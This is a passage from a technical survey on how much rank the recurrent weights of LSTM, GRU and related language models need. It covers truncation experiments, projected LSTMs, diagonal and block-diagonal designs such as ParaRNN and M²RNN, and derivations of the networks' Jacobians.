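The AWD-LSTM is an unusual model to test because it is trained with DropConnect, which sets each recurrent weight to zero with a probability of one half. The same weights stay at zero for a whole training sequence, and then DropConnect draws a new random selection. Merity and colleagues found that removing DropConnect hurt the model more than removing any other part of their recipe, raising the perplexity from 57.3 to 68.9 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 74.9 on WikiText-2.

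Implementations usually double the surviving weights to keep the average unchanged. A weight $w$ then becomes either 0 or $2w$, an error of $-w$ or $+w$, so the errors have exactly the same total energy as the matrix. Truncation to rank 400 would remove 45 per cent of the energy even from a random stack, so in this sense truncation disturbs the weights less than the dropping applied throughout training.

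DropConnect may also favour low effective rank. Suppose that the energy of $W_h$ is divided equally among $k$ directions with singular value $\sigma$, and that the weights are spread evenly over the units. A hidden state of length 1 along one of these directions produces an output of length $\sigma$, and the random errors add a vector with a typical length of

$$\sigma\sqrt{k/H}$$

With $H = 1{,}150$, this error is 9 per cent of the output when $k = 10$ and as large as the output when $k = 1{,}150$. A few strong, widely shared directions therefore transmit information much more reliably than many equal ones. This calculation is for an idealized matrix, and nobody seems to have checked whether DropConnect lowers the effective rank of real recurrent weights.

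Weight decay probably also removed most of the random start. Merity and colleagues trained for 750 passes through the data with a learning rate of 30. The code notes from their lab, Salesforce Research, list a weight decay of 0.0000012 for related character-level models. If the word model used the same value, each update shrank every weight by 0.0036 per cent, and the roughly 270,000 updates on Penn Treebank would have reduced the starting values to less than a thousandth of their original size. In the film review LSTM of Schuessler and colleagues, however, the random start seemed to account for most of the rank. The AWD-LSTM may tolerate truncation partly because so little of its random start is left.

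### Three tasks with ELMo

The other model, ELMo, is a language model that reads text in both directions. Other systems use its hidden states to represent words in context. Winata and colleagues cut the weights of the public ELMo model and measured the effect on three such systems. One rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5). Another classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (SNLI). The third finds the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD) and is scored by F1, which measures how well the words of its answer match the correct answer.

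The standard version of ELMo has two layers in each direction with 4,096 cells each, but it projects their output to 512 numbers before using it again, a design that limits the rank in advance. Its recurrent stacks are 16,384 by 512, so the highest possible rank is 512, and rank 400 is a mild cut. The scores after truncation, in per cent, were:

| Task | No ELMo | Full ELMo | Recurrent, 400 | Recurrent, 10 | Input, 400 | Input, 10 |
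|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 54.11 | 50.40 | 54.34 | 40.58 |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.46 | 87.27 | 88.48 | 78.15 |
| SQuAD | 77.3 | 81.75 | 81.62 | 76.72 | 81.78 | 57.14 |

With the recurrent weights cut to rank 400, the results are nearly the same as with the full model, as expected after removing only 112 of 512 directions. At rank 10, all three systems do worse than without ELMo. SQuAD is the most informative task because ELMo helps the most there, by 4.45 points. SNLI is less informative because ELMo did not improve that system.

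A truncated ELMo can score below the "No ELMo" column and still contain useful information. A system trained on the truncated ELMo's output could learn to ignore it. The very low scores after cutting the input weights therefore suggest that Winata and colleagues truncated ELMo after training the systems that depend on it, and that these systems kept relying on its output after it had changed.

Winata and colleagues say that SQuAD reverses the usual pattern, with the input weights easier to compress than the recurrent weights, but this is true only of mild cuts. At rank 400, compressing the input weights gives a score 0.16 points higher, while at rank 10, compressing the recurrent weights gives a score almost 20 points higher. Their SQuAD results for pruning are harder to use because the table has identical scores for pruned recurrent and pruned input weights at both sizes, 52.02 and 81.73.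 The average it lists for pruned recurrent weights, 80.6, is far too high to include a score of 52.02 unless they tested dozens of sizes, so the 52.02 is probably a copying error.

### Why fine-tuning restores the score

Fine-tuning brought the rank-10 AWD-LSTM from 78.07 to 58.18. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The recurrent weights already had a low effective rank, so truncation removed little that the model was using.
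- The other weights changed during fine-tuning and took over what the truncated matrix used to do.
- Predicting the next word in this text requires little information to pass through $W_h$.

Low rank is a reasonable explanation for the small loss at rank 400, but not for the result at rank 10. At rank 10, perplexity rose by a third before fine-tuning, so the model was using the discarded directions.

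The other weights may well have compensated for the cut to $W_h$ during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced the perplexity from 462 to 88 after the cut to the input weights, even though ten directions were clearly not enough for those weights beforehand. One test would be to freeze everything except the two factors of $W_h$ during fine-tuning. If the perplexity stayed near 78, the repair must have depended on the other weights.

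Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, provide a test of how much recurrence the task needs. They start from the LSTM's equation for the cell state. Written out over all earlier steps, with an empty cell at the start, it becomes

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left( i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t \right) \odot g_j$$

The cell state is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far, where each candidate's weight is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. Levy and colleagues suspected that this sum accounts for most of the LSTM's performance on language tasks and that the recurrent weights inside the candidate and the gates add little.

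They trained several reduced networks from scratch. One computes the candidate from the current input alone but keeps the recurrent weights in the gates. Another removes the hidden state from the gates too, so that every block of $W_h$ is gone and the recurrent rank is zero. A third does the opposite and removes the gates and the memory cell, which leaves a simple recurrent network like Elman's. They kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for ordinary LSTMs, which if anything favours the full model. (The one exception was the simple network for translation, which needed a lower learning rate.)

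| Task and measure | Full LSTM | No recurrence in candidate | No recurrent weights | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium model (perplexity) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Penn Treebank, large model (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| SQuAD, BiDAF system (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| SQuAD, DrQA system (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Grammatical parsing (correct links, per cent) | 90.60 | 90.77 | 90.53 | 87.75 |
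| English–German translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Lower is better for perplexity and higher for the other measures. BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation. Without any recurrent weights, the medium language model did slightly better than the full LSTM, while the large one did 5 per cent worse. Repeated runs of the full large model varied by only about 0.2 in perplexity, so $W_h$ did contribute to that model's performance. Translation lost 1.2 BLEU points, also well beyond the variation between runs.

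A model without $W_h$ can still use context. Its forget gates respond to each new word, so a full stop could clear part of the memory. In the bottom layer, however, the gates would respond identically to every full stop, whatever came before it. The upper layers are less restricted because their input already summarizes earlier words, so depth can partly replace the recurrent weights.

Removing $W_h$ also removes millions of parameters, and Penn Treebank is small enough for large models to memorize. Some of the improvement in the medium model may come from less overfitting. Levy and colleagues did not retune the models to separate this effect from the loss of recurrence.

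Merity and colleagues provide a closer comparison by training a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) with the AWD-LSTM's recipe. A QRNN computes its gates from nearby inputs, and each unit carries its own state forward, with no matrix connecting one hidden state to the next. Their QRNN had four layers of 1,550 units and as many parameters as the AWD-LSTM. Both models reached a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the QRNN reached 56.7 and the LSTM 57.3. On WikiText-2 they were almost equal, with the QRNN at 65.9 and the LSTM at 65.8. Better settings later brought the LSTM to 56.5 on Penn Treebank, so neither design has a clear advantage.

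If a model of the same size can reach this perplexity with no recurrent matrix, the recovery at rank 10 is weak evidence that ten directions are enough to carry the required information. Rank zero might also be enough after fine-tuning. The obvious control is to set $W_h$ to zero in the trained AWD-LSTM and fine-tune it in the same way, but the lowest rank Winata and colleagues report is 10.

### Text where the recurrent weights matter more

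The explanation that little recurrence is needed seems to apply only to models that predict whole words. In *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) trained LSTMs and QRNNs to predict individual characters, and the LSTM did better. On the character version of Penn Treebank, a three-layer LSTM had a loss of 1.175 bits per character, while a QRNN with the same number of parameters needed six layers to reach 1.187. On enwik8, 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia text, the LSTM's loss was 1.232 and the QRNN's was 1.336. The enwik8 comparison is uneven because the LSTM had 47 million parameters and the QRNN 26 million, but the QRNN also did worse than several other recurrent models of about its size.

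They suggest that modeling characters requires a more complex transition between hidden states. A full recurrent matrix lets every unit influence every other unit at the next step, whereas units in a QRNN layer can interact only through the next layer. This explanation is plausible, since a character model must track its position within a word and update its predictions with every letter. Truncating $W_h$ in a character-level LSTM would therefore test low rank harder than any of Winata and colleagues' experiments, particularly on enwik8, which keeps the punctuation, capitals and numbers that the character-level Penn Treebank lacks.

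Average perplexity may also hide a loss of long-range memory, because most words are partly predictable from their immediate neighbours. Even the full AWD-LSTM makes poor use of words it has already seen. When Merity and colleagues added a cache that stores earlier hidden states and raises the probability of recent words, perplexity fell from 57.3 to 52.8 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 52.0 on WikiText-2. On the 161 occurrences of "Meridian" in the WikiText-2 validation text, the cache reduced the total loss by 1,058, or 6.6 per occurrence, which is equivalent to multiplying the word's probability by about 700. If the model already retains such words poorly, a truncation that further damaged this ability would not raise perplexity by much.

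### Weight error and output error

Truncation gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $W_h$ when every entry counts equally, but the goal in compression is to keep the products $W_h h$ close to their original values for the hidden states that occur in use. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini, 2025) describes these two problems for transformers, and the mathematics is the same for a single step of an LSTM.

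Let $C$ be the average of $h h^T$ over many hidden states. The average squared error in the output of the matrix is then

$$\text{average of } \|(W_r - W_h)h\|^2 = \|(W_r - W_h)\,C^{1/2}\|^2$$

Minimizing the right-hand side means truncating $W_h C^{1/2}$ instead of $W_h$, then multiplying the result by $C^{-1/2}$. This gives the same matrix as truncating $W_h$ directly if hidden states vary equally in all directions, but the two results can differ greatly if hidden states vary much less in some directions than in others. Sundrani and colleagues build on an activation-aware method that works similarly but uses a simpler scaling matrix, estimated from sample inputs.

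The 2 by 2 matrix from the beginning, with singular values of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the hidden state typically has a component of 0.01 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). These components contribute 0.019 and 0.1 to the output. Ordinary truncation to rank 1 keeps only the (1, 1) direction, which supplies less than 4 per cent of the output's energy.

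Winata and colleagues' results show that approximating the weights more closely does not always give better performance. They also tried semi-nonnegative factorization, which requires one of the two factors to have no negative entries. Because of this restriction, it can never approximate the weights better than truncation at the same rank. Yet with ELMo's input weights cut to rank 10, semi-nonnegative factorization scored 60.69 on SQuAD and truncation scored 57.14. With the AWD-LSTM's input weights cut to rank 10, truncation gave a lower perplexity before fine-tuning (462 against 485) but a higher one afterward (88.12 against 81.4).

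Closely matching $W_h h$ is an imperfect goal in an LSTM because the product passes through a gate whose sensitivity depends on its current value. A small error in the input to a gate at 0.5 changes its output about 25 times as much as the same error at 0.99. The altered gates then change the next hidden state, so after a few steps the truncated model may visit states that were rare in the data used to measure $C$.

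Sundrani and colleagues address a related problem in transformers by learning which singular values to keep. Their method compares the hidden states of the compressed and original models at the middle layer and just before the output, so it accounts for the effects of the layers in between. When they removed 20 per cent of Llama-2-13B's parameters, the compressed model scored 12 per cent higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than one compressed by a search that sets each layer's rank separately. An LSTM version would have to compare states over whole sequences. It might well find a lower task-sufficient rank than truncation by singular value does, so the ranks in the tables above are upper limits for the models as trained.

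### The missing spectrum

A singular-value spectrum would show directly how concentrated a language model's recurrent weights are, but published examples seem to be rare. Winata and colleagues instead plot the nuclear norm against rank. After truncation to rank $r$, the nuclear norm is the sum of the $r$ largest singular values, so the curve is a cumulative spectrum, but they don't compare it with a random matrix. Rangamani published spectra, but for a modular addition network rather than a language model.

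*State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) plots eigenvalues for small recurrent models trained on artificial languages in which each word depends only on the previous few. Eigenvalues describe what happens when a matrix acts repeatedly. In the state space model, whose hidden state evolves linearly, all but one were smaller than 1 in size, so old information mostly fades. The ordinary recurrent network had several larger than 1. These results don't give an effective rank, because that depends on singular values, which can't be worked out from eigenvalues alone. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of zero but a singular value of 2.

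The spectrum of the AWD-LSTM would be easy to measure. The training code is public, and by Salesforce Research's timings the 500 passes through Penn Treebank take about nine hours on a single graphics card from that period. One could train the model once with DropConnect and once without, then compare each recurrent stack with its shuffled copies. This would show how low the effective rank is and how much of that is due to DropConnect.

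## Models trained with restricted recurrent weights, up to billions of parameters

Truncation lowers the rank of a matrix that was trained without a rank limit. Many engineers instead restrict the recurrent weights before training. If a model with a recurrent rank of at most 100 performs as well as an unrestricted one, then rank 100 is enough for that performance, and training can find suitable weights.

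An unrestricted model may still use more than 100 directions, because ordinary training doesn't strongly favor a low-rank solution over higher-rank ones that predict equally well. Gu and colleagues' angle-tracking networks, for example, did the same task at energy ranks that differed by a factor of six. A poor result at rank 100 is also ambiguous. It may come from the training method rather than the task, since Kliegl and colleagues found factored recurrent weights hard to train from scratch.

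### Projected LSTMs

A projected LSTM shrinks the hidden state before sending it anywhere:

$$h_t = P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$$

The matrix $P$ has $p$ rows and $H$ columns. The layer still has $H$ cells, each with its own gates, but its hidden state has only $p$ entries, and the stored recurrent weights $W_h$ are $4H$ by $p$. The product $W_h P$ maps the $H$ cell outputs to the gates at the next step, and is a $4H$ by $H$ matrix of rank at most $p$. The layer above receives the same $p$ numbers, so the same limit applies to its input.

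Prabhavalkar and colleagues' compressed recognizer has the same kind of shared factor. Lu and colleagues suggest that sharing also makes the recurrent connection easier to learn, because $P$ receives a second error signal from the layer above, which is closer to the output.

The limit applies only to the recurrent path. All $H$ cell values still pass to the next step through their forget gates, so a projected LSTM can have a large memory and a narrow recurrent path. If $P$ cancels a change to the cell state at one step, the change can remain in the cells and reach the hidden state later, when the output gates have different values.

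### Redundancy in speech networks

Lu and colleagues first tested restrictions on a simple recurrent network with three layers of 600 units, trained on 300 hours of noisy speech.

| Restriction | Parameters | Word error rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,850,000 | 43.5 |
| Low rank, lower layers | 790,000 | 54.6 |
| Hashed, lower layers | 790,000 | 49.2 |
| Toeplitz-like, lower layers | 790,000 | 48.4 |
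| Projection, all layers | 635,000 | 43.5 |

The models in the three middle rows all restrict the recurrent weights of the first two layers and the input weights of the second. The low-rank model limits each of these matrices to rank 5. Hashing makes randomly chosen groups of entries share one value. A Toeplitz matrix has a single value along each diagonal, and a Toeplitz-like matrix follows this pattern more loosely. Hashed and Toeplitz-like matrices can have full rank (the identity matrix, for instance, is Toeplitz), and both did better than low-rank matrices with the same number of parameters. Recurrent weights therefore have some redundancy that a singular-value spectrum would not reveal.

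The projected network has projections of 100 dimensions in the first two layers and 200 in the third. It matched the full network with about a third of the parameters, so for this task a recurrent rank one-sixth of the width was enough in the lower layers.

The LSTM experiments used five layers of 500 cells and 2,000 hours of speech. The full network had 9.12 million parameters and an error rate of 33.1 per cent. Projecting to 100 dimensions in the first four layers and 200 in the fifth cut the parameters to 2.41 million and raised the error rate to 33.6 per cent. Using 80 dimensions instead of 100 raised the error rate to 34.2 per cent.

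These ranks are close to those that Prabhavalkar and colleagues reached by truncating and retraining a network of the same shape. Lu and colleagues started from small random weights, so finding a good low-rank solution does not seem to require starting from a full-rank network. But McGraw and colleagues found random initialization inadequate for a narrow projection, so whether it works may depend on the details of training.

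Lu and colleagues then replaced some matrices in the projected LSTM with Toeplitz-like ones, starting with the lowest layer. Replacing the first layer's recurrent weights gave an error rate of 33.4 per cent at 2.23 million parameters. Narrowing the projections to 90 instead gave 33.8 per cent at the same size. Replacing the second layer's input and recurrent weights as well as the first layer's recurrent weights raised the error rate only to 33.9 per cent, but also replacing the third layer's input weights raised it to 35.4 per cent. The lower layers seem to have the most redundancy, which fits the lower ranks near the input in Google's published table.

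Compressing recurrent weights rather than input weights made little difference to the error rate. With two compressed sets of weights, the rate was 33.5 per cent when the second set was recurrent and 33.8 when it was input weights. With four sets, the rates were 34.7 and 34.8. Differences this small may be noise, since two nearly identical networks in the paper, which differ only in whether the first layer keeps its projection, also scored 33.5 and 33.8.

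In the last comparison, compressing all four blocks of the third layer's input weights raised the error rate from 33.9 to 34.8 per cent, and leaving the candidate block uncompressed lowered it to 34.4. Lu and colleagues conclude that this block, which they call the cell state, is critical to preserve. It does seem to matter more than any one gate, since compressing all three gates accounts for the other 0.5 points. But the test compressed only one layer's input weights, using Toeplitz-like matrices, so it doesn't show which recurrent block needs the highest rank. Levy and colleagues removed the recurrent weights from the candidate, and some of their language models improved.

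### Low-rank language models on Penn Treebank

In *Neural Networks Compression for Language Modeling* (2017), Grachev, Ignatov and Savchenko trained projected LSTMs small enough to fit on a phone. They added more widths and other kinds of network in *Compression of Recurrent Neural Networks for Efficient Language Modeling* (2019). All the networks have two recurrent layers.

| Network and units per layer | Full: parameters (millions) | Full: perplexity | Restricted: parameters (millions) | Restricted: perplexity | Rise (per cent) |
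|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 200 | 4.64 | 117.7 | 0.93 | 136.1 | 16 |
| LSTM, 300 | 7.45 | 92.0 | 2.07 | 113.7 | 24 |
| LSTM, 400 | 10.6 | 86.7 | 3.28 | 106.6 | 23 |
| LSTM, 500 | 14.0 | 84.8 | 3.58 | 97.3 | 15 |
| LSTM, 650 | 19.7 | 82.1 | 4.20 | 92.9 | 13 |
| LSTM, 1,500 | 66.0 | 78.3 | 23.7 | 89.5 | 14 |
| GRU, 650 | 18.1 | 92.9 | 3.19 | 111.1 | 20 |
| Simple network, 650 | 16.9 | 124.4 | 8.75 | 134.1 | 8 |

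In the 650-unit LSTM, the projection has 128 dimensions, about a fifth of the width. Grachev and colleagues chose 128 partly because powers of two run efficiently on a phone. They don't give the projection size for the 1,500-unit LSTM, but the model's size suggests roughly 500 dimensions.

The substantial rises in perplexity don't measure the effect of restricting the recurrent weights alone, because the restricted models also have narrower word vectors and a low-rank output layer. When Grachev and colleagues restricted only the output layer of the 1,500-unit LSTM, its perplexity was 89.6, no better than with everything restricted. The output layer could therefore account for the entire rise in that model.

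The 650-unit LSTM behaved differently. Restricting its output layer alone gave a perplexity of 84.1, so most of its loss in performance came from restricting the word vectors or the LSTM layers. The recurrent rank is still probably not the main cause. Winata and colleagues' AWD-LSTM recovered to within 1.5 per cent of its original perplexity with a recurrent rank of 10 in its two large layers, although it was truncated and then fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch at that rank.

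At a similar size, the wide restricted network performed better than the full one. The restricted 650-unit network has 4.2 million parameters and a perplexity of 92.9, while the full 200-unit LSTM has 4.64 million and a perplexity of 117.7. This comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the 200-unit model may have had a poorer training recipe. Going from 200 to 300 units lowered the full LSTM's perplexity by 26 points, more than going from 300 to 1,500 did.

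The GRU lost more than the LSTM of the same width, perhaps because its hidden state is also its only memory. The restricted GRU computes a wide candidate, projects it to 128 dimensions, and mixes the result with its previous 128-dimensional state. Restricting the recurrent rank therefore also shrinks the GRU's memory from 650 numbers to 128, while the projected LSTM keeps all 650 cells.

### The large LSTM language models of 2016

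Google's largest LSTM language models had projections too. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) describes the projection as a bottleneck between hidden states and reports these results on the One Billion Word benchmark, a standard collection of about a billion words:

| Layers | Cells per layer | Projected dimensions | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 0.82 | 54.1 |
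| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.82 | 48.2 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 512 | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1.8 | 30.6 |

The last of these models had the best perplexity, and the rank of its recurrent path cannot exceed an eighth of its width, the same ratio as in ELMo's public model. Most of the 1.8 billion parameters are in the word vectors and the output layer. If the word vectors have 1,024 entries, the two LSTM layers contain about 150 million parameters, compared with about 840 million without projections.

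In the first three rows, the limit on rank stays at 512 while the number of cells quadruples, and perplexity falls by 19 per cent. A larger LSTM can thus perform much better without a higher recurrent rank. The extra cells add both memory and gate weights, and we can't tell from the table how much each helps. In the last two rows, the two-layer model did slightly better than the single-layer model, which had twice the rank limit, so rank was clearly not the only thing that mattered at this size. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-layer model's perplexity was 37.9 instead of 32.2.

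A much narrower projection also gave usable results. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports a perplexity of 48 for a single layer of 2,048 cells with 128 projected dimensions, and 43 for two layers. The single-layer perplexity is about 10 per cent higher than that of the 2,048-cell model with 512 projected dimensions, but the narrower model also had narrower word vectors.

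The benchmark is not a demanding test of memory, though. In the same experiments, an LSTM that could use only 13-word sequences reached a perplexity of 49, almost as good as the ordinary LSTM's. A narrow recurrent path might hurt performance more on text with longer dependencies.

These models provide little evidence about the rank that unrestricted training would produce at 8,192 cells, because their recurrent weights were limited to rank 1,024 or 2,048. One could still measure how much of the permitted rank they use. The stored recurrent matrix of the two-layer model is 32,768 by 1,024, and the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that a random matrix of this shape has singular values within 18 per cent of their typical size. The random matrix would have a participation ratio of 97 per cent of the maximum, compared with 50 per cent for a random square block. Any strong concentration of energy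 in the trained matrix would therefore be easy to detect.

### Diagonal recurrent weights at 7 billion parameters

By 2025 the main obstacle to larger recurrent networks was training time. An LSTM must finish one step before starting the next, while transformers, the standard design for language models, process all the words of a training text at once.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, avoid this wait by treating all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ for every $t$. They guess all the states, measure the error $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$ at each step, and compute corrections $\delta_t$ with Newton's method:

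$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$$

Here $J_t$ is the single-step state Jacobian, which measures how a small change in one state affects the next. The corrections follow a linear recurrence, so a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 2,048 words takes 11 rounds of combining instead of 2,048 consecutive steps. Three corrections were enough for the networks tested, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step computation.

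Combining two steps means multiplying their Jacobians, and this is where the recurrent weights become a problem. For a dense Jacobian with $H$ rows, the cost of each multiplication grows with $H^3$. Danieli and colleagues therefore changed the networks themselves. In their versions of the GRU and LSTM, every recurrent block is diagonal:

$$W_h = \mathrm{diag}(a_1, \dots, a_H)$$

The computation then grows only linearly with $H$. Each unit receives only its own previous value, so a layer of $H$ units becomes $H$ separate one-unit networks. Other parts of the model, mainly the feedforward layers between the recurrent ones, mix the units afterwards.

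They trained both networks at four sizes and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba2, a recurrent design whose state evolves linearly. The perplexities were:

| Size | GRU, diagonal | LSTM, diagonal | Transformer | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 18.56 | 18.40 | 17.00 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.90 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.97 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.19 | 9.16 | 9.55 | 8.62 |

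At the smallest size, the recurrent networks' perplexity was 8 to 9 per cent worse than the transformer's, and at the largest it was about 4 per cent better. Mamba2 had the best perplexity at every size. Perplexity somewhat overstates how well the recurrent networks perform. At 2.9 billion parameters, the diagonal GRU and the transformer had almost equal perplexity, but the GRU scored 24 per cent on a set of multiple-choice science questions and the transformer scored 31. At 7 billion, the GRU scored 40 per cent on the same questions and the transformer 34.

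These results show that language models of this size can work without recurrent weights that mix different units, but they don't show how much the recurrent weights contribute. The three diagonal blocks in each of the 32 layers have 4,096 weights each, which is fewer than 400,000 in total out of the model's 6.76 billion. Danieli and colleagues also limit the size of these weights during training to keep long sequences stable. The networks can carry most of their memory through the gates, and a short convolution gives each layer direct access to the last few words.

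The diagonal weights are useful on at least one small task, parity, in which a network must report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Single layers of the diagonal GRU and LSTM solved it perfectly, while Mamba2 did no better than chance. For this task, Danieli and colleagues had to remove the limit on the size of the recurrent weights.

### Full rank without mixing

The rank of a recurrent matrix doesn't determine how much it mixes the units. A diagonal matrix can have full rank, as half the identity matrix does, and mix nothing. A matrix whose entries all equal $1/H$ has rank 1 but mixes completely, because every unit receives the average of all units.

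Two matrices can even have identical spectra and mix very differently. With four units, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0&0&0\\0&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0\\0&0&0&0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0.5\\0.5&0&0&0\\0&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All eight singular values are 0.5. Under $A$, a change to the first unit stays there and halves at each step, while under $B$ it moves to the second unit, then the third, then the fourth. Singular values don't depend on which units the directions involve.

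The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries, so a rank measure depends only on how unequal those entries are. Danieli and colleagues initialized their diagonal matrices with Gaussian random numbers. The mean fourth power of such numbers is three times the square of their mean square, so the participation ratio of an untrained diagonal block is about $H/3$, compared with $H/2$ for a dense random block. Using the dense baseline would therefore make a diagonal block appear to have low-rank structure even before training.

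The entries themselves are more informative here. In the diagonal GRU, each unit has a single number at each step for how much of a small change it passes on, and multiplying these numbers over several steps shows how much of the change remains in that unit. If the text is fixed, the change can't spread to other units in the same layer, though it can affect any unit in the layers above. A researcher could catalogue such a layer one unit at a time, without searching for special directions.

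### Dense blocks

Between dense and diagonal weights lies the block-diagonal design, which divides the units into groups and allows mixing only within a group. FlashRNN, a set of fast routines for recurrent networks, uses this design, and so does xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM, in its sLSTM cell. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, explain that the reason lies in the hardware. A graphics chip has many small processors, each with a little fast memory. A small block fits into that memory and can stay there from step to step, whereas a large dense matrix forces the processors to exchange results through slower memory at every step. (Danieli and colleagues call sLSTM linear and its companion mLSTM nonlinear, but they seem to have swapped the two.)

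Dividing 1,024 units into four groups of 256 cuts the number of recurrent weights to a quarter, but the rank can still be 1,024. The singular values of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks combined. If the blocks are random and fairly large, these values follow the same distribution as those of one dense random matrix of the full width. Rank measures therefore can't distinguish the two designs, and it makes more sense to calculate them for each block.

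Mishra and colleagues also propose a new nonlinear network, M²RNN, with dense recurrent weights inside very small groups. Each group, or head, stores a 64 by 16 matrix $S_t$ instead of a vector:

$$Z_t = \tanh(S_{t-1} W + k_t v_t^T), \qquad S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t$$

The column $k_t$, the row $v_t^T$ and the forget gate $f_t$ depend only on the input. The recurrent matrix $W$ is 16 by 16 and acts on each of the 64 rows of the state in the same way. In the 410-million-parameter model, the recurrent matrix for a layer's full state can have rank 86,016, but only 21,504 separate weights determine it. A researcher would have to examine at most 16 directions in any one $W$. Training starts with $W$ equal to the identity, so every rank measure begins at its maximum.

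M²RNN was compared with other designs at 410 million and 7 billion parameters. The larger models use about 1.1 billion of their parameters for each word. The last column gives the average score on six tests of finding information in a text.

| Design | Perplexity, 410 million | Perplexity, 7 billion | Retrieval, 7 billion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 33.74 | 17.65 | 19.4 |
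| GRU | 25.80 | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 22.92 | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 22.93 | 13.73 | 41.8 |
| Transformer | 23.32 | 14.94 | 45.5 |

As in the ParaRNN comparison, the GRU does worse than the transformer at the smaller size and slightly better at the larger one. But its retrieval score is little more than half the transformer's. A recurrent network can evidently match a transformer on perplexity and still be much worse at retrieving specific facts from earlier in the text.

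Mishra and colleagues criticize ParaRNN for using diagonal weights, which they say greatly limit what a recurrent network can compute. They test this ability by having a network read a series of rearrangements of three objects and track the resulting order. After training on sequences of 128 steps, the GRU and M²RNN were both at least 99.5 per cent accurate on sequences of 512. The task is probably harder than parity for a diagonal network, because the order of the rearrangements matters, but neither paper tests a diagonal network on it. Neither paper compares diagonal and dense versions of the same large language model either, which would show how much mixing between units helps.

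Mishra and colleagues partly answered this question by varying the two dimensions of each head's state in M²RNN, adjusting the number of heads to keep the model at about 410 million parameters. By their formula for the state size, doubling the number of columns from 16 to 32 leaves the total state unchanged but lets each $W$ mix 32 numbers instead of 16. This lowered perplexity by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Doubling the number of rows doubles the state and leaves each $W$ the same size. With 16 columns, this lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 2.8 per cent. At least over this narrow range, enlarging the state helped more than letting each $W$ mix more numbers.

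## How a change to the hidden state spreads through an LSTM or GRU

Adding a small edit $\delta$ to the state at step $t-1$, with the text held fixed, changes the state at step $t$ by approximately $J_t\,\delta$, where $J_t$ is the one-step state Jacobian. The entry of $J_t$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of state value $i$ at step $t$ with respect to state value $j$ at step $t-1$. Multiplying $\delta$ by each step's Jacobian in turn approximates the change after several steps.

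### The Jacobian of an Elman network

If the squashing function is $\tanh$, its derivative is one minus the square of its output, so

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, W_h$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix and the square applies to each element. The diagonal matrix only rescales the rows of $W_h$. A unit at 0.9, for example, passes on 19 per cent of a small change in its input. The Jacobian therefore has the same rank as $W_h$. (Tumma and colleagues print the factor as $1 - \tanh^2(h_{t-1})$, which seems to be a slip.)

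### The Jacobian of an LSTM

An LSTM's state consists of $c_t$ and $h_t$ together. The derivative of the gate function $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating the equation for the cell state gives

$$\delta c_t = f_t \odot \delta c_{t-1} + G_t\, \delta h_{t-1}$$

$$G_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} f_t (1-f_t)\big) W_{hf} + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_t i_t (1-i_t)\big) W_{hi} + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t (1-g_t^2)\big) W_{hg}$$

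with all products inside the brackets taken element by element. The terms of $G_t$ are the effects of a changed forget gate, a changed input gate and a changed candidate. For the hidden state,

$$\delta h_t = M_t\, \delta c_t + Q_t\, \delta h_{t-1}$$

where $M_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big)$ and $Q_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t)\, o_t(1-o_t)\big) W_{ho}$. Writing $F_t$ for $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ and combining the two equations gives the full Jacobian:

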